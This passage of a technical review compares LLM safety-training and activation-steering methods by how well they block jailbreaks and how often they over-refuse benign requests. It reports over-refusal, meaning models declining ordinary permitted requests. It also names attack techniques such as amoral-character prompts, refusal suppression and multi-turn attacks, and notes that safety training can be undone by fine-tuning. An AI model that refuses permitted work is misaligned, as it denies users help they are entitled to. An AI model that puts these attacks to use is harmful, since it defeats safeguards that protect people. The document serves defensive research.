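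Representation Bending did well in its designers' own tests, although Llama's scores fell in coding (from 56.3 to 52.4) and on hard reasoning problems (from 62.3 to 58.8). The share of benign WildJailbreak prompts answered fell by only 0.4 points on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but from 98.8% to 82.8% on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B.

Representation Bending did much worse in a 2026 retest. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared several safety methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using XSTest and CoCoNot, another test of over-refusal. With Representation Bending, Llama refused 87.8% of the benign XSTest prompts and 80.5% of those in CoCoNot, and Qwen refused all of them in both tests. Qwen's MT-Bench score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.82 to 0.10, but its MMLU accuracy only went from 76.4% to 76.3%, so MMLU did not reveal the damage.

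The conflict most likely comes from bad settings. Representation Bending's penalty doesn't limit how far harmful states move, so settings that work on one model could easily move them too far in another. If so, the method doesn't always cause mass refusal, but a developer who applies it to a new model still risks causing it.

RR did much better in the retest. On Llama, it cut the average ASR from 43.0% to 12.0%, while XSTest refusals barely changed (10.9% to 11.3%) and CoCoNot refusals fell from 7.4% to 5.4%. On Qwen, it reduced refusals on both tests, but the ASR only fell from 63.2% to 50.9%, so the penalty had little effect overall. The retest did not include OR-Bench, where RR had performed worst in 2024.

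### Why benign neighbours suffer first

The training loss usually has no term for a benign neighbour, so what happens to it depends on how the trained weights generalise. The arithmetic of LoRA gives a first idea of that. An adapted layer adds $BAx$ to its usual output for an input $x$. Write the neighbour's state as a harmful state plus a difference, $x_b = x_h + d$. Then

$$BA\,x_b = BA\,x_h + BA\,d.$$

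If $d$ is small, the neighbour gets nearly the same push as the harmful request, unless the adapter has learned to respond strongly to $d$. The retain loss trains the adapter to do this only for the kinds of difference that appear in the retain set.

In the earlier two-number example, the average harmful state scored 7.8 along the direction $\hat r$, the benign neighbour scored 5.0, and the two ordinary harmless prompts scored 3.0 and 2.6. An adapter whose push is proportional to this score would push the neighbour 64% as hard as the average harmful state, and the ordinary prompts 38% and 33% as hard. This is only an approximation, because real models have many layers and nonlinear steps between the adapter and the answer, but it predicts that answers to benign neighbours should degrade more than answers to ordinary harmless prompts.

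Hidden states in real models fit this picture reasonably well. *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (Pan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) projected the last-layer state of each prompt's final token onto two dimensions. Harmful and harmless prompts formed separate clusters, and the hard OR-Bench prompts, which models tend to refuse, often lay near the border between them. Projecting thousands of dimensions onto two can mislead, so the paper's next step provides more useful evidence.

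They tried to predict which harmless prompts a model would refuse from the positions of the hidden states alone. Their method, RASS, has four steps:

1. Have a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite them as harmless ones that still look harmful.
2. Find "anchor" prompts among the rewritten ones that several models refuse.
3. Compute the direction $v$ from the average harmful state to the average anchor state, scaled to length one.
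4. Score every other rewritten prompt $\tau$ by how closely its shift from the harmful prompt $s$ it came from follows that direction, and keep those with the highest scores:

$$\mathrm{Score}(\tau) = \frac{\big(g(h(\tau)) - g(h(s))\big)\cdot v}{\big\|g(h(\tau)) - g(h(s))\big\|_2}$$

Here $g$ is the projection into fewer dimensions. Llama-2-7B refused 6.0% of the whole pool of English prompts and 61.3% of those that RASS selected. For the 70B version, the figures were 5.6% and 35.8%. Position in hidden-state space clearly carries information about refusal in these models. It carried much less in an 8B model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, where the rate rose from 1.6% to 2.1%. The test is partly circular, because the anchors are prompts that models already refuse, and RASS selects more prompts like them. It shows that refused prompts have similar hidden states, but not that closeness to the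 border causes the refusal.

Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness and refusal separately, which complicates the idea of a single border. Chua and colleagues traced both directions through Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most similar around layer 12 and diverged in the later layers, becoming almost perpendicular by layer 27. Among successful attacks, prompts that asked the model to play an unrestricted character activated the harmfulness direction but suppressed the refusal direction. Prompts that another model had reworded to seem innocent did the reverse.

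The model could also make two kinds of error on a benign neighbour. It might wrongly rate the request as harmful, or rate it correctly and still lean towards refusing. RR treats the two cases alike because its loss depends only on the angle between the whole old state and the whole new one. Chua and colleagues used their analysis mainly to explain attacks, so it is still unclear how often each error occurs on benign requests.

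### Adding the boundary to the loss

The obvious remedy is to include benign requests close to harmful ones in the retain set. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *X-Boundary* and added a new loss term. They wanted to defend against attacks that spread a harmful request over several turns of conversation, which ordinary RR was too weak to stop. Adding multi-turn examples to RR's harmful set made the model safer but greatly increased over-refusal.

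For the retain set, they sampled up to 500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench and had GPT-4o write helpful answers. The new separation loss acts on pairs of a benign neighbour with its helpful answer, $x_b$, and a harmful request with a refusal, $x_r$:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_\theta(x_r),\, h_{\theta_0}(x_b))\big)$$

The penalty $L_{\text{sep}}$ falls to zero when the new state of the refusal is at a right angle to the original state of the benign neighbour. The full loss is $c_r L_r + c_e L_e + c_s L_{\text{sep}}$, where $L_r$ is the retain loss and $L_e$ is RR's rerouting loss. The coefficients follow the same kind of schedule as in RR.

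Suppose a refusal has the state (3, 4) and a benign neighbour has (4, 3). Their cosine is 0.96, so the separation loss is high. Moving the refusal to (−3, 4) brings the cosine to zero. The separation loss moves refusals because Lu and colleagues expect the other two losses to push harmful states towards them, which would move those states away from the benign neighbours too. This may not happen, because the rerouting loss doesn't direct states towards refusal and RR models often produce gibberish. The separation loss also conflicts with the retain loss, because the retain set includes refusals. Moving one from (3, 4) to (−3, 4) adds 6 to the retain loss.

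The term helps, whatever the exact mechanism. Lu and colleagues added the components one at a time to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. ActorAttack is one of their multi-turn attacks, and the other four columns give the percentage of harmless prompts that the model refused. OKTest and PHTest are collections similar to XSTest.

| Training | ActorAttack ASR (%) | XSTest | OKTest | OR-Bench | PHTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
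| None | 58.5 | 6.8 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 13.7 |
| RR with single-turn data | 36.5 | 12.0 | 16.0 | 14.3 | 26.0 |
| + multi-turn harmful data | 16.5 | 23.6 | 27.7 | 36.0 | 52.0 |
| + benign neighbours in the retain set | 15.0 | 14.0 | 18.0 | 11.7 | 35.3 |
| + separation loss (X-Boundary) | 16.5 | 8.4 | 14.0 | 8.0 | 28.7 |

MMLU scores stayed between 67.7 and 68.3 in every row. Even plain RR with single-turn data raised refusals on all four tests, by 5 to 12 points. These increases are larger than Zou and colleagues found on WildChat but much smaller than the increase in the outside OR-Bench test, though the prompts, training runs and methods of counting refusals all differed.

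Most of the recovery came from the benign neighbours in the retain set. Their effect was largest on OR-Bench, as expected, because the training prompts came from the same collection. Lu and colleagues did filter out the test prompts. On the other three tests, the separation loss lowered refusals by a further 4 to 7 points. PHTest refusals remained at twice their original level, so the remedy is incomplete even on this model.

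On Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, adding benign neighbours without the separation loss raised the ASR of another multi-turn attack, RedQueen, from 11.5% to 30.0%. Including the separation loss lowered it to 13.5%. This may be because protecting benign states close to the border with harmful ones also protects some harmful states, unless another term keeps the two apart.

X-Boundary did best on Qwen2.5-14B-Chat, the largest model Lu and colleagues tried. RR with multi-turn data raised XSTest refusals from 4.0% to 43.6%, while X-Boundary raised them only to 5.2%, with almost the same ASR against ActorAttack (23.5% and 25.0%, respectively). They also measured the angle between the hidden states of benign neighbours before and after training. Adding neighbours to the retain set reduced this angle, and the separation loss reduced it further. Training moved the hidden states of benign requests less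 in the model that refused fewer of them, as the border explanation predicts.

### Tying refusal to recognised harm

HARC, the method that Chua and colleagues propose, works on the two directions they had studied. The idea is to make the model refuse when it recognises harm, and only then. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the hidden state at the last token of the user's instruction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the cosine between the refusal direction and the state at the formatting token that follows. The loss on harmful prompts is

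$$L_h = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

and on harmless prompts

$$L_b = \max(0,\, p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, p_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first loss is zero once both cosines reach the margin $m$, and the second is zero once neither is positive. HARC applies the same pair of losses to the average state over the first 32 tokens of the response, using directions computed at those tokens, because in some attacks the harm appears only once the model starts writing. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its next-token probabilities on harmless ones close to the original model's. HARC recomputes the directions every 200 steps because they go out of date as the model changes.

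RR has no counterpart to $L_b$. Its retain loss tries to keep a benign state exactly where it was, even if the original model already leaned towards refusing that request. HARC actively pushes benign states away from refusal, which may be why it ended up with less over-refusal than the original model on three of the four comparisons:

| Model | Version | Average ASR (%) | XSTest refusals (%) | CoCoNot refusals (%) |
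|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Original | 43.0 | 10.9 | 7.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuning on refusals | 15.7 | 23.9 | 27.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARC | 9.2 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Original | 63.2 | 9.1 | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning on refusals | 25.7 | 33.9 | 40.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARC | 13.3 | 2.6 | 4.2 |

Average scores on five tests of general ability were unchanged or slightly higher. HARC and fine-tuning on refusals used the same training data, so better data can't be the explanation. Chua and colleagues credit the coupling of the two directions, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because plain fine-tuning also lacked the term that keeps probabilities on harmless text from changing.

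They also attribute the small effect on benign requests to the narrow target, two directions out of thousands. The loss covers only those directions, but the adapters can change anything outside them, and only the term on next-token probabilities limits this. HARC also has safety weaknesses. Attacks that disguise a request as a programming task activate both directions only weakly, and they still succeeded 29% of the time on Llama and 34% on Qwen. Someone with access to the weights can undo the training with about 160 harmful examples.

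### Training on matched pairs

Much of the improvement seems to need a loss on hidden states. Pan and colleagues tried direct preference optimisation, which trains only on outputs, with prompts that RASS had picked from near the border. Their Qwen2.5 model's refusals on the hard OR-Bench prompts fell only from 52.3% to 49.5%, compared with 50.8% after training on randomly chosen prompts.

Another method that trains only on outputs did much better by using pairs. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) tried to make Qwen3-8B refuse requests for political manipulation while still answering factual questions about politics. When they trained on refusals of harmful political prompts alone, the model refused 84.75% of them, up from 9.47%, and its rate of unsafe answers on three general benchmarks fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But it also refused 74% of the safe prompts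 in XSTest, up from 2%, which a test of harmful answers alone would have missed.

To help the model distinguish harmful requests from benign ones, they had a generator write a harmful paraphrase and a benign counterpart of each harmful training prompt, both on the same subject. The model learns to refuse the paraphrase in the ordinary way. On the benign counterpart, a KL term keeps its next-token probabilities close to those of the original model. Because the two prompts share a subject, the model can't rely on the subject alone to decide which one to refuse. In terms of the earlier formula, each pair is a direct example of the difference $d$ between a harmful request and its benign counterpart.

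López-Ávila and colleagues tested this on 1,539 held-out pairs of benign and harmful requests. The model's refusal rate fell from 32.94% to 4.16% on the benign requests and from 91.88% to 87.72% on the harmful ones. This trade-off is probably worthwhile if the additional harmful requests the model failed to refuse involve political persuasion, but it might not be if they involve nerve agents.

The source of the benign answers also matters. In a separate comparison, XSTest refusals fell from 15.2% to 5.2% when Qwen3-8B's own answers replaced those from an outside source. The held-out pairs came from an earlier set of prompts but were made by the same procedure, so their wording may be easier for the model than that of real users' requests. The results also cover only one subject and one 8-billion-parameter model.

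## What does steering towards refusal cost benign requests?

Steering towards refusal can make a model refuse most benign neighbours. In one test on Gemma 3 4B, adding a refusal vector to every prompt cut the share of benign neighbours the model answered from 98.8% to 28.4%. Newer methods steer only some prompts, or steer each prompt by a different amount. They usually do less damage, but how much less depends heavily on the model, and no method is best on every model.

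### One vector for every prompt

The simplest method is plain steering, $h' = h + \alpha v$, also known as activation steering or AST. To find $v$, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, attached 100 typical refusal openings ("Sorry I can't") and 100 compliant ones ("Sure! Let me") to each of 100 ordinary instructions, which gave 10,000 contrasting pairs. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each opening and took the direction along which the two groups varied most. The instruction is the same within each pair, so the vector should capture refusal and not harmfulness.

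Even with a clean vector, the method can make a model refuse harmless requests. When steered this way, the small model Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B declined to name two countries that use the euro.

Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, measured the damage on larger models. With a refusal vector applied on every prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused every harmful request under seven kinds of attack, but it answered only 4.0% of the safe prompts in XSTest, down from 92.4%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, steered the same way, still answered 71.6% of the XSTest prompts but solved only 1% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, down from 96%.

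Two studies from 2024 tried to reduce this damage. *Steering Without Side Effects* (Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2024) introduced KL-then-steer, which adds the steering vector during training and adjusts the weights until the steered model's next-token probabilities on benign prompts are close to those of the unsteered model. The operator then steers the retrained model. This method adds a training term for benign prompts, which steering normally lacks, but it loses one of steering's main advantages, that it needs no training.

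In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) looked for a more precise direction using a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild each hidden state as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a large dictionary. They found features linked to refusal in Phi-3 Mini. Amplifying these features made the model harder to attack but lowered its scores on general benchmarks, even on prompts unrelated to refusal. Using a more precise direction is evidently not enough to prevent this loss when the operator steers the model on every prompt.

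### Steering only when a condition is met

Lee and colleagues' own method, conditional activation steering or CAST, adds a switch. It uses a second vector $c$, the condition vector, which they extract from harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way as $v$:

$$h' = h + f(s)\,\alpha v, \qquad s = \mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, sim is cosine similarity, and $f$ is 1 if $s$ is on the chosen side of a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise. A search over the training data determines the threshold, the layer, and whether to steer above or below the threshold.

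Writing out the projection simplifies the score:

$$s = \frac{|h\cdot c|}{\|h\|\,\|c\|}$$

The score therefore measures how closely the state lines up with $c$, and a state and its exact opposite get the same score. (In practice, Lee and colleagues also pass the projection through a squashing function, which keeps this symmetry.) For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the rule found by the search was to steer whenever the score at layer 7 was below 0.048, so steering is applied to states nearly at a right angle to the condition vector.

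In its designers' tests on Hermes 2 Pro, the switch raised refusals of harmful prompts from 19.3% to 83.3%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 1.0% to 2.4%. On Qwen 1.5 Chat, refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% for harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% for harmless ones. However, the 500 harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, the same collection of everyday instructions as the harmless training prompts, and few of them resemble harmful requests.

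Sheng and colleagues later found that, with CAST, all three models they tried scored 0% on both mathematics tests, because the switch misclassified the problems as harmful requests and the models refused them. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, CAST again steered states that scored below a threshold, and most mathematics problems did. This kind of rule may be especially risky because states unrelated to $c$ also tend to score low, so the switch could come on for prompts that are merely unfamiliar.

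### Scaling the push

A switch is all or nothing. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, compute a separate strength for each prompt. They start from three groups of prompts: harmful ones that the model refuses, harmful ones that it answers, and benign ones that it answers. Let $\mu_{r}$, $\mu_{a}$ and $\mu_{b}$ be the average hidden states of these groups. The two directions are

$$d_R = \mu_r - \mu_a, \qquad d_H = \mu_b - \mu_a.$$

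The first points towards refusal. The second, which they call the harmfulness direction, actually points towards harmlessness. The method locates a new prompt along both, turns each position into a strength with a fitted straight line, and steers:

$$\lambda_r = w_r\,(h-\mu_a)\cdot d_R + b_r, \qquad \lambda_c = w_c\,(h-\mu_a)\cdot d_H + b_c$$

$$h' = h + \lambda_r d_R + \lambda_c v_H, \qquad v_H = d_R\, d_R^\top d_H$$

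To fit the line for $\lambda_r$, they recorded how much steering it took to make the model refuse each harmful prompt that it had answered. For $\lambda_c$, they recorded how much steering it took to make the model answer benign OR-Bench prompts that it had wrongly refused.

They describe this as steering along two directions, but the last formula shows that the state moves along only one. The product $d_R^\top d_H$ is a single number, $k$, so $v_H$ is just $k\,d_R$. Where both terms apply, the whole update reduces to

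$$h' = h + (\lambda_r + k\lambda_c)\, d_R.$$

AdaSteer still steers with a refusal vector, but it uses the harmfulness direction to set the strength for each prompt. That strength can be close to zero or even negative.

On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the share of attacks refused rose from 38.1% to 91.9%, and the share of benign XSTest and OKTest prompts answered rose from 94.4% to 97.9%. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of benign prompts answered fell from 95.0% to 91.1%. The OR-Bench prompts used for fitting are similar in style to those in XSTest and OKTest, which probably helped the results on benign prompts.

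### AlphaSteer's null-space constraint

The aim of Sheng and colleagues was a guarantee that benign states would not move. They replace the fixed vector with a matrix $\Delta$ that computes the push from the state itself:

$$h' = h + \lambda \Delta h$$

They want $\Delta h$ to be zero for benign states and equal to a refusal vector $r$ for harmful ones. If the benign states are the columns of a matrix $H_b$, the first requirement becomes $\Delta H_b = 0$. Every row of $\Delta$ must then be orthogonal to every benign state, which means it lies in the left null space of $H_b$.

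$H_b$ has one column per prompt and can be very wide, so the method uses the smaller square matrix $H_bH_b^\top$, which has the same left null space. If $x^\top H_b = 0$, then $x^\top H_bH_b^\top = 0$. Conversely, if $x^\top H_bH_b^\top = 0$, multiplying on the right by $x$ gives $\|H_b^\top x\|^2 = 0$, so $x^\top H_b = 0$.

The eigenvectors of $H_bH_b^\top$ with eigenvalue zero span the null space. If these are the columns of $U$, the matrix $P = UU^\top$ keeps the part of a state in the null space and deletes the rest, so $PH_b = 0$. Then $\Delta = WP$ meets the first requirement for any $W$.

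That leaves $W$ free to meet the second. Let $H_m$ hold the harmful states, let $R$ hold a copy of $r$ for each of them, and write $X = PH_m$. AlphaSteer minimises

$$\|WX - R\|^2 + \mu\|WP\|^2,$$

where $\mu$ discourages very large entries. Setting the derivative to zero gives $W(XX^\top + \mu PP^\top) = RX^\top$, hence

$$W = RX^\top\,(XX^\top + \mu PP^\top)^{+},$$

with $^+$ for the pseudoinverse, which stands in for the inverse when a matrix has none. No gradient training is needed. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the calculation took 90 seconds.

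The earlier two-number example is too small for this method. Its harmless states, (1, 3) and (3, 1), already span the whole plane, so no direction is left over for steering. Give each state a third number, then, which is 0 for the harmless prompts and 2 for the harmful ones:

$$H_b = \begin{pmatrix}1&3\\3&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad H_bH_b^\top = \begin{pmatrix}10&6&0\\6&10&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad P = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

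The eigenvalues are 16, 4 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is (0, 0, 1). The harmful states are (4, 6, 2) and (6, 6, 2), and $P$ reduces both to (0, 0, 2). If the refusal vector is (3, 4, 0) and $\mu$ is zero, the solution is

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&1.5\\0&0&2\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix sends both harmful states to (3, 4, 0) and both harmless ones to zero. It also sends a benign neighbour at (3, 4, 0) to zero, although a plain refusal vector would easily have made the model refuse that request. But it sends a neighbour at (3, 4, 1) to (1.5, 2, 0), which is half the refusal vector. With $\lambda$ at 1, this raises the neighbour's score along the old refusal direction from 5.0 to 7.5, above the threshold of 5.3, and the model refuses. The guarantee covers only combinations of the benign states in the training data.

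In real models it is weaker still. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000 benign prompts, while a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. With so many more prompts than dimensions, there is normally no direction in which every benign state is exactly zero. They therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues as if they were zero, typically for 60% of the directions. The error this causes is easy to work out. If $\ell_i$ are the eigenvalues treated as zero, then

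$$\sum_{h\in H_b}\|Ph\|^2 = \mathrm{tr}(PH_bH_b^\top P) = \sum_i \ell_i.$$

If these eigenvalues are small, steering moves the benign training states little on average, but it may still move an individual state a lot. In the toy example, steering would add a tenth of the refusal vector to a harmless prompt whose third number was 0.2.

The approximation worked well in Sheng and colleagues' tests. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 91.9% of attacks, up from 48.0%, and answered 91.2% of the safe XSTest prompts, down from 92.4%. Its GSM8K score rose from 81% to 84%. When the researchers removed all mathematics from the benign data, Llama's score stayed at 84%, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 95% to 91%. When they replaced $W$ with a small two-layer network, Llama refused slightly more attacks but answered only 63.6% of the XSTest prompts, so the linear map helps protect benign requests.

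### Tests by rivals

These methods tend to do well in the papers that propose them and badly in papers about a competitor. CAST barely affected harmless prompts in its own paper but severely damaged math performance in AlphaSteer's. AlphaSteer's paper also reports that RR cut Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's GSM8K score from 81% to 48%, far more damage than RR did in most other comparisons. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which proposes a rival method with a separate strength for each token, reports a worse trade-off between safety and usefulness for AlphaSteer on three models. The gap was widest on Qwen2.5-7B, where AlphaSteer's own paper had reported almost no loss.

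This can happen without bad faith, because each method has several settings and researchers naturally spend more effort tuning their own method. A fairer comparison would have to come from a group that developed none of the methods being compared.

### PatchBench

*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail et al., October 2026) makes such a comparison. It treats steering as a repair for a model that has answered a harmful request it should have refused. The operator wants to fix that failure and leave everything else alone. The benchmark therefore starts from harmful requests that the model is confirmed to have answered.

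To find clear safety failures, researchers collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public datasets, kept 15,314 after manual filtering, and gave each one to eight open models. The WildGuard classifier picked out 6,380 answers that were unsafe and did what the user asked. A language model then ranked each model's unsafe answers by harmfulness, comparing them in pairs. The researchers read each model's top 200 and kept the 50 clearest failures, 400 in total. In one of these, a model explained how to silence a pistol with common tools.

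For every failure, Mistral Large wrote 29 related prompts:

- 19 harmful variants: ten paraphrases, two translations, three changes of punctuation, three with spelling or grammar mistakes, and one with upper and lower case swapped.
- 5 structural neighbours, which keep the form of the request but replace the harmful aim with a benign one.
- 5 harmful-word neighbours, which use the harmful request's key words in a benign question.

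The harmful neighbour correction score is the percentage of the 20 harmful prompts (the original and its variants) that the steered model refuses. The benign neighbour preservation score is the percentage of the 10 benign prompts that it does not refuse. Each model has 50 failures, so each pair of scores is based on 1,000 harmful and 500 benign prompts.

Canesse and colleagues tested all four methods on five of the models. Each cell below lists harmful correction first, then benign preservation.

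| Model | Unsteered | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
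| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

They also measured MMLU accuracy on the four smaller models:

| Model | Unsteered | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.5 | 45.7 | 63.1 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 62.0 | 40.4 | 60.8 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.3 | 62.1 | 68.2 | 62.5 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.4 | 41.2 | 57.9 | 54.4 | 48.2 |

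AST did the most damage to benign requests on all four smaller models. On Gemma, AdaSteer corrected about as many harmful prompts and preserved 58.3 points more of the benign ones, so most of AST's damage there was unnecessary. However, AST's strength may have been set fairly high, because Canesse and colleagues chose it to maximise refusal while keeping the text coherent.

MMLU is a poor measure of how CAST affects benign requests. On Llama-3.1-8B, CAST lowered MMLU by 0.07 points and benign preservation by 26.3 points. On Gemma, it lowered them by 0.52 and 22.0 points.

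The reason becomes clear from a comparison with AST, because CAST used the same refusal vector at the same strength and differed mainly in having the switch. Suppose the switch comes on for a share $g$ of the benign neighbours, that those prompts fare as they do under AST, and that the others fare as they do in the unsteered model. For Llama,

$$70.8 = 47.8\,g + 97.1\,(1-g),$$

which gives $g \approx 0.53$. The same sum for MMLU gives about 0.01, since CAST lost 0.07 points where AST lost 6.2. This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that the switch came on for about half the benign neighbours and almost no exam questions. It easily told a chemistry exam from a bomb recipe, and it often failed to tell a harmful request from a harmless one about the same thing.

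AlphaSteer had the opposite problem on Mistral and Gemma, where it preserved about 95% of benign neighbours but lost about 10 points on MMLU. Canesse and colleagues built its null space from Alpaca and CoCoNot, which don't look much like exam questions preceded by worked examples. The hidden states of such prompts may lie partly outside the protected space, like the neighbour at (3, 4, 1).

On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer preserved 73.8% of PatchBench's benign neighbours, although the same model had answered 91.2% of XSTest in Sheng and colleagues' tests. AdaSteer dropped further, from 97.9% on XSTest and OKTest in its original tests to 65.3% on PatchBench. Part of AdaSteer's drop may come from the data, because Canesse and colleagues fitted it with prompts from Alpaca and CoCoNot instead of OR-Bench. PatchBench's neighbours are also probably harder, since each one is modelled on a request that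 had already got past the model's own defences.

The methods ranked differently on Llama-4-Scout, a model with 109 billion parameters, than on the small models. AST raised harmful correction by 44.5 points and lowered benign preservation by only 4.1. AlphaSteer raised harmful correction by 61.7 points but lowered benign preservation by 23.8, the worst preservation of the four methods. Methods that corrected more still tended to refuse more benign prompts, but a developer who relied on results from small models could easily have chosen the wrong method for this one.

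Small gaps in the table mean little, because Canesse and colleagues give no error bars and CAST's benign preservation fell by about 10 points on both Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma when they had GPT-4o write the neighbours instead, though the order of the methods, averaged over the four smaller models, stayed the same. WildGuard agreed with human annotators on 92.6% of 202 sampled responses. It missed refusals more often than it wrongly labelled other responses as refusals, so the true preservation scores are probably slightly lower.

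### Words or form

Harmful-word neighbours reveal lexical overblocking, where a model refuses a benign prompt because it contains words from the harmful one. For the pistol request, such a neighbour might ask why a silenced pistol still makes a noise. Structural neighbours reveal structural overblocking, where a model refuses a benign prompt because it has the same form as the harmful one. For the same request, a structural neighbour might ask how to make a bicycle run silently using only common tools.

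The mix of mistakes varied with both the method and the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaSteer often refused benign requests because of their form but rarely because of their wording, while AdaSteer refused many because of their wording. CAST's mistaken refusals were mostly due to form on Llama and mostly due to wording on Gemma. AST often made both kinds of mistake on both models.

Structural overblocking is more surprising than lexical overblocking, and older tests are likely to miss it. XSTest mainly checks for the lexical kind, so a method can do well on it and still refuse harmless requests because of their format. Some of the original PatchBench prompts are multiple-choice questions, and their structural neighbours keep that format. All four methods work on hidden states that carry information about format as well as meaning, so if the harmful training prompts share a format that the benign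 ones lack, a method can learn the format. The obvious fix is to give both sets the same mix of formats, much as the matched pairs in output training gave both sides the same subject.

### Steering against preference training

PatchBench compares steering methods only with one another. A developer who can retrain the model would also want to know whether steering is better than ordinary training. In their September 2026 paper, Guan and colleagues compared direct preference optimisation (DPO) with three steering methods, using the same 5,406 prompts for all of them, each with one safe and one unsafe response. None of the three is CAST, AdaSteer or AlphaSteer:

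- Contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds the average difference between the hidden states of safe and unsafe responses.
- Probe-based steering trains a linear classifier to separate the two and adds its weight vector.
- Flow-based steering trains a small network to carry unsafe states towards safe ones, and moves each state along the learned path in three steps.

They then fine-tuned each model on 20,000 harmless Alpaca examples, as a company might to make a model more helpful in general, and did not repeat the DPO or recompute the vectors. The table shows averages over Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B before and after this fine-tuning. The AIM attack asks the model to play an amoral character, and refusal suppression tells it not to use the usual refusal phrases.

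| Method | ASR, AIM | ASR, refusal suppression | Over-refusal (XSTest) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.411 → 0.735 | 0.288 → 0.394 | 0.205 → 0.169 | 0.659 → 0.661 |
| DPO | 0.027 → 0.436 | 0.017 → 0.149 | 0.277 → 0.175 | 0.653 → 0.666 |
| CAA | 0.407 → 0.739 | 0.291 → 0.398 | 0.217 → 0.164 | 0.663 → 0.659 |
| Probe-based | 0.409 → 0.735 | 0.289 → 0.391 | 0.203 → 0.164 | 0.657 → 0.661 |
| Flow-based | 0.308 → 0.602 | 0.198 → 0.358 | 0.281 → 0.308 | 0.616 → 0.600 |

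Before the fine-tuning, DPO was clearly the best choice. It almost eliminated successful attacks, while flow-based steering stopped far fewer and over-refused about as often.

CAA and probe-based steering were harmless mainly because they had little effect. Stronger vectors didn't help much. At layer 16 of Llama, quadrupling the strength of the CAA vector raised the attack success rate over a mix of attacks to 0.618, from 0.388 without steering, while over-refusal fell from 0.115 to 0.020. The vector from unsafe to safe responses was pushing the model towards compliance. A safe response is often a helpful answer rather than a refusal, so this direction need not resemble the refusal direction.

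The effects also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Almost all of DPO's increase in over-refusal came from the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, where over-refusal rose from 0.476 to 0.692. On Llama it fell slightly, from 0.108 to 0.088. Flow-based steering's loss on MMLU came from the same small model, whose score dropped from 0.576 to 0.432, while the other two scored slightly higher than before. Both methods did little harm to benign users on the two larger models.

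Harmless fine-tuning made even the unprotected models easier to attack, and it removed much of DPO's benefit. On Qwen2.5-14B, the AIM attack's ASR against the DPO version rose from 0.067 to 0.869. DPO's extra over-refusal also largely disappeared, so the fine-tuning may have partly undone the DPO training as a whole.

Fine-tuning made flow-based steering much less effective against attacks, but its over-refusal rose further, to 0.308, because the operator was still applying the same intervention to a model that had changed. The outcome also depended on the layer. On Llama, the ASR under AIM fell from 0.153 to 0.099 after fine-tuning with steering at layer 16, but rose from 0.077 to 0.712 with steering at layer 8, which had looked like the better choice before. Anyone who steers a model should therefore recompute the intervention and repeat the tests after every update, including tests on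 benign neighbours.

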